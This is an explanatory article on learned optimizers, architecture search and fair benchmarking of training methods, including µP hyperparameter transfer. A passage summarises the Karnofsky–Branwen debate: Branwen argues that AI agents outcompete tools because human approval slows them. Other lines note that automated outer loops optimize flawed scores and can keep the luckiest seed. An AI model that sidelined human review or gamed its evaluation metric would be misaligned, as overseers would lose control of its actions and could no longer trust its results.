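# Learned Optimizers, Meta-Learning and Architecture Search: When AI Systems Direct Their Own Training

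## The decisions in a training run and the claim that AI should make them

Learned optimizers, meta-learning and architecture search let software make some of the decisions that engineers otherwise make by hand when they train a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training fits the weights to data, and a training run is one complete fitting, from the starting values to the final model. A learned optimizer is a formula for adjusting weights, and researchers train the formula itself on many tasks. Meta-learning is the broader term for training a system to learn, and architecture search is an automated search over possible network structures. Language models now do some of this work too, as research agents that propose, code, run and evaluate training experiments.

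### How a network learns

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on some data, and lower is better. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent therefore moves every weight the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A network can have just one weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. If its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, the right weight is 3. The squared-error loss is (2*w* − 6)², and its gradient is 8(*w* − 3). If training starts at *w* = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The gradient is now −9.6, so the next step moves the weight to 2.28, and the loss falls to about 2.07.

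With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight jumps to 5.8, then back to −0.92, and the loss climbs from 16 to 31 to 61. In this example, every step multiplies the distance from the right answer by 1 − 8 × the learning rate, so any value above 0.25 moves the weight further away each time, and 0.125 reaches the answer in one step. The 8 comes from the data, so a different example would have a different best learning rate. For a network with billions of weights, nobody can work out the best value with a line of algebra, so it has to come from experience, a fitted formula or trial runs.

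Real runs compute the gradient on a batch, a small sample of the data, which makes each gradient a noisy estimate. Momentum deals with some of the noise by stepping along a running average of recent gradients: jitter that points one way in one batch and the other way in the next cancels out, while a steady slope adds up. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, kept that average and added another, of the squared gradient. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes Adam as roughly momentum combined with RMSprop, an older rule that scales the step separately for each weight. The step is

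$$\text{change in weight} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate, *m̂* the averaged gradient, *v̂* the averaged squared gradient, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero.

Because of this division, the step stays the same if every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, since top and bottom grow together. In the example above, Adam's first step from *w* = 1 would be almost exactly the size of the learning rate, whether the gradient was −16 or −1,600. Kingma and Ba point out that steps generally stay roughly within that bound, which makes a sensible learning rate easier to guess in advance. They suggested defaults of 0.001 for the learning rate, and 0.9 and 0.999 for the fraction of each average kept at every step. Their convergence proof covers only convex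 losses, which are bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, and neural network losses are not convex. For neural networks, the case for Adam was that it did well in experiments. The settings for each rule compared were chosen by searching a dense grid, so even this hand-designed rule depended partly on search.

### The choices around the step

The update rule is one of several decisions in a training run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, documents a full training recipe, meaning all the choices for a run. The larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights.

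| Decision | What it settles | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | The formula that turns gradients into weight changes | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest |
| Hyperparameters | Settings fixed outside ordinary weight training | Learning rate of 0.0002 at its peak and 0.00002 at the end; batches of up to 94.4 million tokens |
| Architecture | The structure of the network | 61 layers, each with 384 specialised sub-networks, of which six work on any given token |
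| Data | What the model trains on, and in what order | 33 trillion tokens, filtered to remove auto-generated and templated web text; sequences that lengthen from about 4,000 tokens to a million |
| Code | The programs that carry out the arithmetic | A custom kernel that overlaps calculation with communication |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a GPU or similar chip. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each update. Muon is a newer rule that computes the update for a whole matrix of weights at once. Dividing 33 trillion tokens by the largest batch size gives at least 350,000 updates, all made under this one set of choices.

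The decisions in the table affect one another. A new update rule requires a new search for the learning rate unless the updates are adjusted, so DeepSeek rescaled Muon's updates to work with a learning rate suited to AdamW. Engineers also have to make decisions during the run. DeepSeek's runs had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) that kept recurring even after a return to an earlier saved state. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the layers that hold the specialised sub-networks. They found two remedies: capping certain values, and using slightly older weights to decide which sub-network handles each token. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that it is an open question why these remedies work.

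Recipes also go out of date quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor model that keeps Muon for the matrices but replaces AdamW with a third update rule for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer. The run was longer, at 45 trillion tokens, and finished without instability.

### Inner loop and outer loop

Those hundreds of thousands of updates form the inner loop, which changes the weights while the recipe stays fixed. In the outer loop, a person or program changes one part of the recipe, trains a model with it (usually a smaller model, or for a shorter time), scores the result, and keeps or drops the change.

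Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes an outer loop run by people. The company, which hosts and trains open models, was building SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Each trial starts from a text file of settings. One such file specifies a data mixture of 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics, a network with 16 layers, the AdamW update rule and a peak learning rate of 0.0005. The standard trial trains a model of one billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The engineers change one thing per trial so that they can tell which change caused an improvement.

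They ran more than 100 trials. Together with debugging and a restart after a fault that appeared only at full scale, these took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run, so about 37% of all the compute went to deciding how to train. An automated procedure would have to reduce that compute or justify it by producing a better model. Automation is plausible partly because the file is a short list of names and numbers, which a program can write as easily as a person can.

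Intuition is a poor guide to what should go in the file. Hugging Face reports that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training text. Trials are also hard to score. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on general web pages because the next word is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. The engineers therefore also compared trials on sets of test questions. A program in charge of the outer loop needs a score too, and it will improve whatever score its designers give it, even if that score is a poor measure.

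### The proposal to keep AI as a tool

The argument that AI should take over these decisions grew out of a dispute about safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he objected that the charity had overlooked a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it.

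Karnofsky described the difference between a tool AI and an agent AI using two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity given the existing data. The tool AI then presents the calculation to a person, while the agent AI executes the action. He argued that programmers can leave out the execution step as long as they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought people should picture even very advanced AI this way by default.

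Two of the objections Karnofsky took up concern training. One was that powerful AI would come from systems that rewrite themselves, and that such systems must be agents. He replied that people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of self-improvement to produce a new tool. The other was that a system has to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can report what further data would help and why. People could then relax their review of such requests, field by field, once the tool had proved reliable.

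He later lost some of his confidence. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk, but no longer believed it. In the longer write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. His concession was about how easy agents are to build, which leaves open whether an agent, once built, learns better.

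### Branwen's argument that agents learn better

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes that further claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the essay is about acting, and the point there is economic: a person who must approve each step slows everything down. If human review takes half the time of every decision, no improvement elsewhere can more than double the pace. The more unusual part is about learning. An algorithm that can learn which actions pay off can also work on training itself, where the "actions" are choices such as which example comes next. Branwen concludes that agents will end up more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. (The essay also has a short proof that an agent can always at least match a tool, since it can decline to act.)

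The essay sorts these actions by where they occur. Some happen while a network computes an answer, such as choosing which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. Three other groups match the decisions in a training recipe.

Among the actions internal to training, Branwen lists the gradient itself, the size and direction of the step for each weight, the overall learning rate and its schedule, and the choice of examples for each batch. The essay recasts gradient descent as a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model for situations where each choice affects the next. At each step, a controller picks from several candidate batches or learning rates, and the resulting drop in loss can serve as the reward.

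*Actions internal to data selection.* Suppose a collection holds 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. A classifier trained on it will learn to answer "dog" every time. Drawing more often on the rare class helps a little, but the classifier cannot learn much about other cats from one photograph, so it is better to collect more. In active learning, a program selects the examples from an unlabelled pool whose labels would most improve the model, and requests those labels. Branwen goes further and describes a system that queries a search engine for useful training images.

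*Actions internal to network design.* Engineers routinely let software search for a good learning rate. Branwen sees no difference in principle between choosing a learning rate and choosing the number or type of layers. All are hyperparameters, and people choose some of them by hand only because searching over everything has seemed too hard. As an extreme case, Branwen imagines a service where customers upload their data and specify how much errors cost them. A controlling network then searches over architectures and settings, weighs the cost of GPU time against the cost of errors, and applies what it learned from thousands of earlier customers.

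The essay covers code by outlining a talk by Jeff Dean of Google. Dean proposed using learned methods wherever engineers now rely on rules of thumb, and his examples include fast kernels and update rules. With code included, every row of the table above is a candidate for automation.

Branwen's main reason for letting AI make these decisions is that most data teaches a model very little. Once the model predicts a common case well, another thousand copies add almost nothing, while a single example from a region it has never seen may add a lot. The other reason is the number of possibilities. Random movements of a robot arm will practically never grip an object, so a dataset of them contains almost no successes to learn from, whereas an agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. Both are good reasons to choose data actively. The second also applies to architecture search,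 where the combinations multiply too. Neither gives much support for a learned update rule or a learned learning-rate schedule, so the case for those has to rest on measured results. The essay cites dozens of papers here, most of them from 2016 to 2019, but does not compare the gains with the compute that each search used.

Branwen admits that such systems are harder to implement and can take far more computation to train. Sample efficiency, the amount learned from a given amount of data, could rise or fall, because each part may learn from fewer examples while the added machinery needs examples of its own. Branwen claims that performance is better in the limit, and that the gap probably widens as hardware and datasets grow. A team with a fixed budget and a deadline is not working in the limit, so the essay could be right about the long-term trend and still be bad advice for the team's next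 run.

The essay opens its passage on network design with a forecast by François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library. On 7 January 2019 he wrote that within ten years the training and architecture tricks published from 2015 to 2019 would be "entirely superseded by automated search techniques". With two years left before the January 2029 deadline, DeepSeek's recipe still rests on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and still uses AdamW for part of the network. Both date from 2017. One company's recipe cannot settle the forecast, but the word "entirely" makes it hard to fulfil.

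### What has to be judged

Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Branwen is about what counts as an "action." Branwen's essay treats choosing a learning rate as one. In Karnofsky's scheme, a program could work out the same learning rate and print it for an engineer to copy into the file. When a trial lasts a day and a half, an hour of human review adds less than 3% to the time. SmolLM3's main run, however, made roughly five million updates in 30 days, almost two a second. People cannot approve these updates one by one, but they can approve in advance the procedure that makes them. DeepSeek took a similar approach to loss spikes. When a detector finds a spike, it automatically rewinds the run a short way and switches on one of the remedies for a while. The model being trained has no part in the decision.

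Two questions remain. Do automated choices beat those of a competent team with the same compute? If they do, is self-directed training necessary, meaning that the system being trained or its direct predecessor makes the decisions, or would an ordinary search program run by a person do as well?

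## Setting up a fair comparison with hand-designed training

Papers that introduce a new update rule often report that it trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026; first version 2025) retested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. None was more than 1.4 times as fast, and on the largest model the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. People designed most of these rules by hand, but an automated method can also look better than it is if the baseline is poorly tuned or the test models are small.

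### Fix the target

"Faster" training can mean using fewer tokens, update steps, arithmetic operations or hours. In a fair test, researchers choose the target loss and which of these resources to measure before they train any models. Otherwise, the winner can depend on a choice they make after seeing the results.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. On the language models, Muon's average loss over the run was 3% to 4% lower when both optimizers had processed the same amount of text, but AdamW was ahead by 3% to 7% when both had run for the same time. Muon won on the image classifiers in both comparisons. Muon's updates involve extra matrix arithmetic and took up 56% to 70% of its training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's.

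Those runs used a basic implementation of Muon and, for the language models, only 4,096 tokens per update. The amount of extra arithmetic depends on the size of the matrices, not the number of tokens, so it takes up a much smaller share of each step when batches contain millions of tokens. Wen and colleagues measured training in tokens because good code can keep the overhead below 10% per step, but teams may not achieve that in practice. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generation networks of 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at any given step, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time at all four sizes.

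A fair test also has to compare optimizers at the end of the run. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while this happens. An early lead is therefore a poor predictor of the final result.

Turning a lower loss into a speed-up takes one more step. Wen and colleagues trained AdamW on different amounts of data and fitted a curve for each model size:

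$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

Here *D* is the number of tokens, and α, *B* and β are fitted constants. The fitted curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the new rule's loss. If the new rule used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

This conversion magnifies small errors, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) take loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% in compute. Slightly under-tuning the baseline is therefore enough to produce a large apparent speed-up.

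### Tune both sides equally

Many papers on new update rules took their AdamW baseline from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the peak learning rate in that recipe for a model of 100 million weights, AdamW trained up to twice as fast. A reported twofold speed-up could therefore come entirely from a poorly tuned baseline.

Giving both optimizers the same settings can make the comparison unfair, because the best values may differ. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each update, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a rule that an automated search discovered. Wen and colleagues tuned each rule separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold.

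Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, show that default settings inherited from earlier work can determine which optimizer wins a comparison. They trained 2,900 models over about 30,000 GPU-hours, and one of their tests revisited SOAP. Its inventors had reported that it beat AdamW in a comparison that used settings from a popular codebase. Semenov and colleagues let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped an extra term from the loss. With those changes, AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million weights.

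The number of tuning trials also affects the comparison. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each rule on each task, then calculated how a team would do with fewer. With one randomly chosen setting, the average loss is 7.5% above the best available for AdamW and 13.7% above it for Muon. With five trials, the gaps drop to 0.4% and 1.7%. A method can win after long tuning and still be the wrong choice for a team with only one attempt. A comparison should give both sides the same number of trials and state that number.

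### Hold out tasks and repeat over seeds

A training method refined on a few tasks may work well only on those tasks. The risk is greatest for learned methods, because the outer loop has fitted them to particular tasks, and testing on the same tasks can't show whether they work on others. The most thorough public test with held-out tasks is AlgoPerf, a contest from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which proposed it, attributed stalled progress to the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms.

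Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. An entry could control the update rule, the choice of data for each batch and the batch size. The organisers fixed the networks and the hardware, and timed how long each entry took to reach a target score on eight workloads:

- predicting clicks on advertisements
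- reconstructing MRI scans
- classifying images, with two different networks
- recognising speech, with two different networks
- predicting properties of molecules
- translating text

After entries closed, the organisers drew six variants of these workloads, with small changes to the networks. An entry that failed on a variant also lost its score on the original workload.

The competition had two tuning tracks. In the external-tuning track, entrants supplied one range of hyperparameters, or a list of five settings, for all the workloads. The organisers ran five trials and kept the fastest. They repeated this five times with different random seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights) and scored the median. In the self-tuning track, each run had a single trial and three times the time limit, and any tuning counted towards that limit.

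Meta's Distributed Shampoo, which works on whole matrices as Muon does, won the external-tuning track. It took about 28% less time on average than the baseline, a close relative of AdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no preset learning-rate schedule, won the self-tuning track with about 8% less time, and no other entry in that track beat the baseline. Two of the losing entries were versions of a learned optimizer that a researcher had meta-trained on small tasks. They took about 2.6 and 2.7 times as long as the baseline, even though the calculation counts each failed workload as finishing at the time limit. This poor result comes from one design by one researcher, and the optimizer had to train networks far larger than those it was meta-trained on.

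Results on the image classifier ResNet-50 show why running several seeds matters. The baseline, Distributed Shampoo, and one other entry each reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions, but none reached it in three, the minimum for a valid score. A paper that used a single seed could have reported either success or failure for the same method, and a program that can rerun a trial at will can keep only the seed with the best result.

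Average speed-ups can hide failures too. The entry CASPR Adaptive had the third-highest average speed-up, at 24%, but earned a valid score on only four of the eight workloads and finished eighth on the leaderboard. The official score therefore counts how many workloads an entry completes within various multiples of the fastest time.

Scoring the entries took about 49,240 hours, or more than five and a half years, on a machine with eight GPUs. To reduce this, the organisers recommend cutting the repetitions from five to three and replacing the six variants with one or two new workloads, since the variants hardly changed the rankings. New workloads would also be a harder test for learned optimizers, because a slightly altered network may still resemble the tasks the optimizer was trained on.

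### Test at several model sizes

A gain measured at one model size may not hold at the size that matters. Wen and colleagues trained models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and found that the speedup of Muon and similar rules over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon still had lower loss but no longer scored better on test questions, averaging 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW. From fitted curves, they predict that AdamW would be slightly ahead at 7 billion.

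Qiu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the settings got worse as the models grew. When they used a scaling rule, a formula that sets the learning rate and weight decay from the network's width and depth, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they kept the small model's settings instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had also used a formula for their largest models, but at 1.2 billion weights they checked it with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have run with slightly worse settings at that size.

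Later results suggest that the gain need not fade. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts ordinary Muon's gain at about 10% for 1.2 billion weights, but a modified version gained 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and did better on test questions, while using batches twice as large. This is evidence that Muon works at scale, but it is impractical to tune both optimizers at this size as thoroughly as Wen and colleagues tuned theirs on small models. The prediction for 7 billion weights now looks too pessimistic, but a speed-up from a single small model is still weak evidence.

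Batch size and run length need the same treatment. When Semenov and colleagues tested optimizers on models with 720 million weights, SOAP beat AdamW in shorter runs but lost to it in the longest. AdEMAMix and MARS, two modifications of Adam, did best in those tests, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP outperformed MARS. They attribute some of the disagreement to learning rates but most of it to batch size, because Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. Careful benchmarks can rank optimizers differently, so a team should trust the one whose conditions are closest to its own.

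### Charge for the search

An automated method has a cost that a comparison of finished runs leaves out. Suppose a search costs *S*, an ordinary training run costs *C*, and the search finds a recipe that saves a fraction *s* of each later run. Without the search, *N* runs cost *NC*. With it, they cost *S* + *N*(1 − *s*)*C*. The search pays when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to

$$N \times s \times C > S$$

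If the search uses 20% as much compute as one training run and saves 5% per run, the savings match the compute used by the search after four runs, and the fifth brings a net gain. Larger savings reduce the number of runs needed. A speed-up of 1.1 saves about 9% of a run, since 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, and a speed-up of 1.4 saves about 29%.

| Saving per run | Runs needed if the search costs 20% of a run | Runs needed if it costs 58% of a run |
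|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 12 |
| 9% (speed-up of 1.1) | 3 | 7 |
| 29% (speed-up of 1.4) | 1 | 3 |
| 50% (speed-up of 2) | 1 | 2 |

The 58% is the compute Hugging Face used on trials, debugging and a restart for SmolLM3, relative to the main run. The table also shows how errors in earlier steps affect later ones. A team that expects a speed-up of 1.4 but gets 1.1 needs three runs instead of one to recover the compute used in the smaller search.

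*S* has to include the failed trials and, for a learned optimizer, the meta-training. If the search replaces tuning that engineers would otherwise have done, the compute for that tuning should be subtracted from *S*. *N* counts only the runs for which the result stays useful, which may be few. DeepSeek, for example, had already replaced part of its update rule by the next model. However, a search on small proxy models uses the same compute however large the final run is, so even a small percentage saving on a single very large run can exceed the compute spent on the search, provided that the gain holds at full size.

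### Compare the models after fine-tuning

Nearly all these tests score pretraining, the long first run on general text. Developers then fine-tune the model for a particular use by training it further, and the model with the lower pretraining loss isn't always better afterwards. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a pretraining method that makes a model less sensitive to later changes in its weights. On one dataset of code, models pretrained this way forgot 80% less for the same fine-tuning loss.

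Li, Gai and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, 2026) tested whether Muon's advantage survives fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million weights in nearly 600 runs, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, instructions and music in about 29,000 more. They measured learning by the loss on the new task, and forgetting by the loss on the original kind of text. Because a higher learning rate in fine-tuning increases both learning and forgetting, they tried many rates and compared the best trade-offs.

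Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining data it also had the better trade-off after fine-tuning, but with enough data AdamW overtook it. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest model and at only 10 for the largest. For comparison, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per weight.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by measuring how well a correct prediction withstands disturbance. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Their measure is the gap between the correct token's score and the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means that a disturbance is less likely to give a wrong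 token the top score. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio when there was little data, while those trained with AdamW had the higher ratio when there was a lot. Li and colleagues also proved a similar trend for a simple one-matrix memory after a single update, though the proof compares Muon with plain gradient descent, not AdamW.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different measure. They pretrained models of 1.2 billion weights on up to 193 billion tokens, about 160 per weight, far beyond the point where AdamW overtook Muon in the largest models of Li and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the models on a broad mixture of tasks and averaged their scores on six sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Models that used Muon throughout scored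 27.6, those that used AdamW throughout scored 22.0, and those that switched from Muon to AdamW scored 24.7. The three repetitions varied only the fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from chance variation in pretraining.

Both studies can be right. Li and colleagues treat a decline in general text prediction as a drawback, while Zhao and colleagues found that less forgetting did not bring higher scores. A team choosing between the two rules should fine-tune a model trained with each one on the team's own task, then score both models on what its users need. An automated search based only on pretraining loss would have picked Muon in both studies.

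## Setting learning rates and other hyperparameters

A program can look for a good learning rate by trying several, but each try on a full-size model takes a complete training run. Developers of large language models who have described their methods mostly tune small models instead and use a formula to calculate the settings for the large one. Some of these formulas come from theory, and others from fitting the results of many small runs.

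### What automated search costs

Random search draws each setting from a range, trains a model with it and keeps the best result. The chance that at least one of *k* independent trials lands in the best 5% of the range is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Five trials give a 23% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured what this means for a fixed compute budget. They tuned a translation model with 40 million weights and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With enough compute for five full-size trials, random search reached a median score of 35.00 and a 25th percentile of 33.62. The same compute was enough for 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide. When the researchers transferred the resulting settings to the full-size model with the rule described below, the median rose to 35.33 and the 25th percentile to about 35.27.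 On a model with 211 million weights, the budget allowed only three full-size trials, and the loss diverged in two out of three searches.

Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the loss for every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then tries a setting with either a low predicted loss or high uncertainty. This usually takes fewer trials than random search, but each trial is still a full run, and most have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Twenty trials of a 30-day run, one after another, would take about 20 months.

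Population-based training avoids the wait by training a group of models side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of the worst models with those of the best, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training. With 20 models, it might replace the bottom four with copies of the top four and multiply their learning rates by 0.8 or 1.2. Because the settings change during training, the method finds a whole schedule in the time of one run, though it uses the compute of 20. It also selects models by their current score, which can make the population settle on low learning rates too early. Lowering the rate often reduces the loss at once, even where a higher rate would have led to a better final model. The crossing loss curves that Wen and colleagues observed are a reason to distrust this kind of selection.

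Learning-rate-free methods need only one run. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best fixed rate depends on the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, which nobody knows in advance. Methods such as D-Adaptation and Prodigy use the gradients seen so far to calculate a lower bound on this distance, and raise the rate as the bound grows. Schedule-free methods remove the need to choose how the rate should fall towards the end of training, but someone still has to choose the main learning rate. They average the weights over many steps, which cancels noise that a falling rate would otherwise suppress. Schedule-Free AdamW won the AlgoPerf self-tuning track, which is good evidence that this approach can work without repeated trials. The evidence is weaker for language models, because Wen and colleagues list both kinds of method as related work but did not benchmark them.

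### Why the learning rate should fall with width

A formula can replace full-size trials if it predicts how the best settings change as a model grows. Maximal update parametrization (µP) does this for width, the number of units in each layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it for plain gradient descent, and *Tensor Programs V* later extended it to Adam.

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

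$$h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Let δ be how fast the loss rises as *h* goes up. The gradient for weight *wᵢ* is then δ*xᵢ*. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so early in training each weight moves by about the learning rate, η, in the direction that lowers the loss. If an input is positive, its weight moves one way; if it is negative, its weight moves the other way. Either way, the product *wᵢxᵢ* shifts in the same direction, and all *n* shifts add up:

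$$\Delta h \approx -\eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\delta) \cdot (|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|)$$

If a typical input has size 1, the output of a unit with *n* inputs and learning rate η changes by about *n* × η. With 256 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, the change is 2.56. With 8,192 inputs and the same rate, it is about 82, which is enough to wreck the network. The wider layer has 32 times as many inputs, so its learning rate should be 0.01 / 32, or about 0.0003.

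The starting weights are random, so their contributions largely cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of *n*. Starting weights of size 1/√*n* therefore keep the output steady, while the updates have to shrink as 1/*n*.

The embedding table looks up one row of numbers for each token instead of adding up *n* inputs, so its learning rate can stay the same at any width. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network keeps the hidden layers stable but makes the embeddings learn very slowly. µP avoids this by giving each kind of layer its own learning-rate rule. It also starts the output layer with smaller weights and changes how the network scales its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Once a model follows these rules, engineers can tune a narrow version and copy the settings to the wide one.

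### The GPT-3 experiment

The best-known test of this method used GPT-3, in a version with 6.7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues made a proxy model with the same number of layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left about 40 million weights. They then ran a random search over six settings, including the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Of the 467 runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. The compute for a run is roughly proportional to weights × tokens, so the search cost

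$$\frac{40\text{ million} \times (350 \times 4 + 117 \times 16)\text{ billion}}{6.7\text{ billion} \times 300\text{ billion}} \approx 7\%$$

of the full run. About a fifth of the proxy runs diverged, a failure that would have been very expensive at full size.

The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Its test scores were close to those of the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. Two other differences between the runs may explain some of the gain. The run with the original settings mistakenly used an older method of encoding word positions. It also used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, while the researchers switched the model with transferred settings to 32-bit because it kept diverging. The experiment shows that a search that takes little compute can find good settings for a model 168 times larger, but it does not show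 how much the settings improved the model.

Yang and colleagues found that settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer well with this method, because the right amount depends on both the amount of data and model size. Proxy models also had to meet certain minimums, such as a width of about 256 and 5,000 training steps.

### Extending the rule to depth and new optimizers

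Large models are usually deeper as well as wider. In a Transformer with *L* layers, each layer adds its output to a running total. The total grows in proportion to √*L* if the additions are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and in proportion to *L* if they point the same way. Depth-µP, an extension of µP, corrects for the first case by dividing each layer's contribution by √*L*. CompleteP, another extension, corrects for the second by dividing it by *L*.

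*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that Muon's best learning rate stayed about the same across depths under CompleteP-style scaling but shifted under Depth-µP-style scaling. Those experiments left out weight decay, which most large runs use. Researchers have since worked out similar rules for Scion, an optimizer related to Muon (*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, 2026), and for networks that combine Transformer layers with state-space models (*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, 2026).

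Each new optimizer or architecture therefore tends to need its own derivation. The tests also use models much smaller than the largest ones built in practice. According to the hybrid-architecture paper, the largest published tests on pure Transformers used 6.7 billion weights in the original work and 10 billion in a later study, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion.

### Weight decay and the embedding layer

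The 1/*n* rule assumes that all the weight changes push a unit's output in the same direction. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that in language models this assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. An update that suits all the examples in a batch lines up poorly with any one of them. Later in training, the wide and narrow networks they measured responded about equally to a given percentage change in their weights, so the wide network no longer needed smaller changes.

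Kosson and colleagues attribute the transfer of learning rates to weight decay. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay. Updates make the weights grow and decay makes them shrink. Once the two balance, the percentage change per step is proportional to √(ηλ). In the example above, widening the network cuts η from 0.01 to 0.0003. If λ stays at 0.1, the percentage change falls by a factor of √32, or nearly six. If λ rises to 3.2 to compensate, ηλ stays at 0.001 and the percentage change is the same in both networks. In tests on models with up to a billion weights, learning rates transferred well only when λ was raised in this way.

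The adjustment that made µP work also cancelled its main correction for most of the run. Its remaining effect is a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues got much of the same benefit from a longer warm-up, the initial period in which engineers raise the learning rate from near zero.

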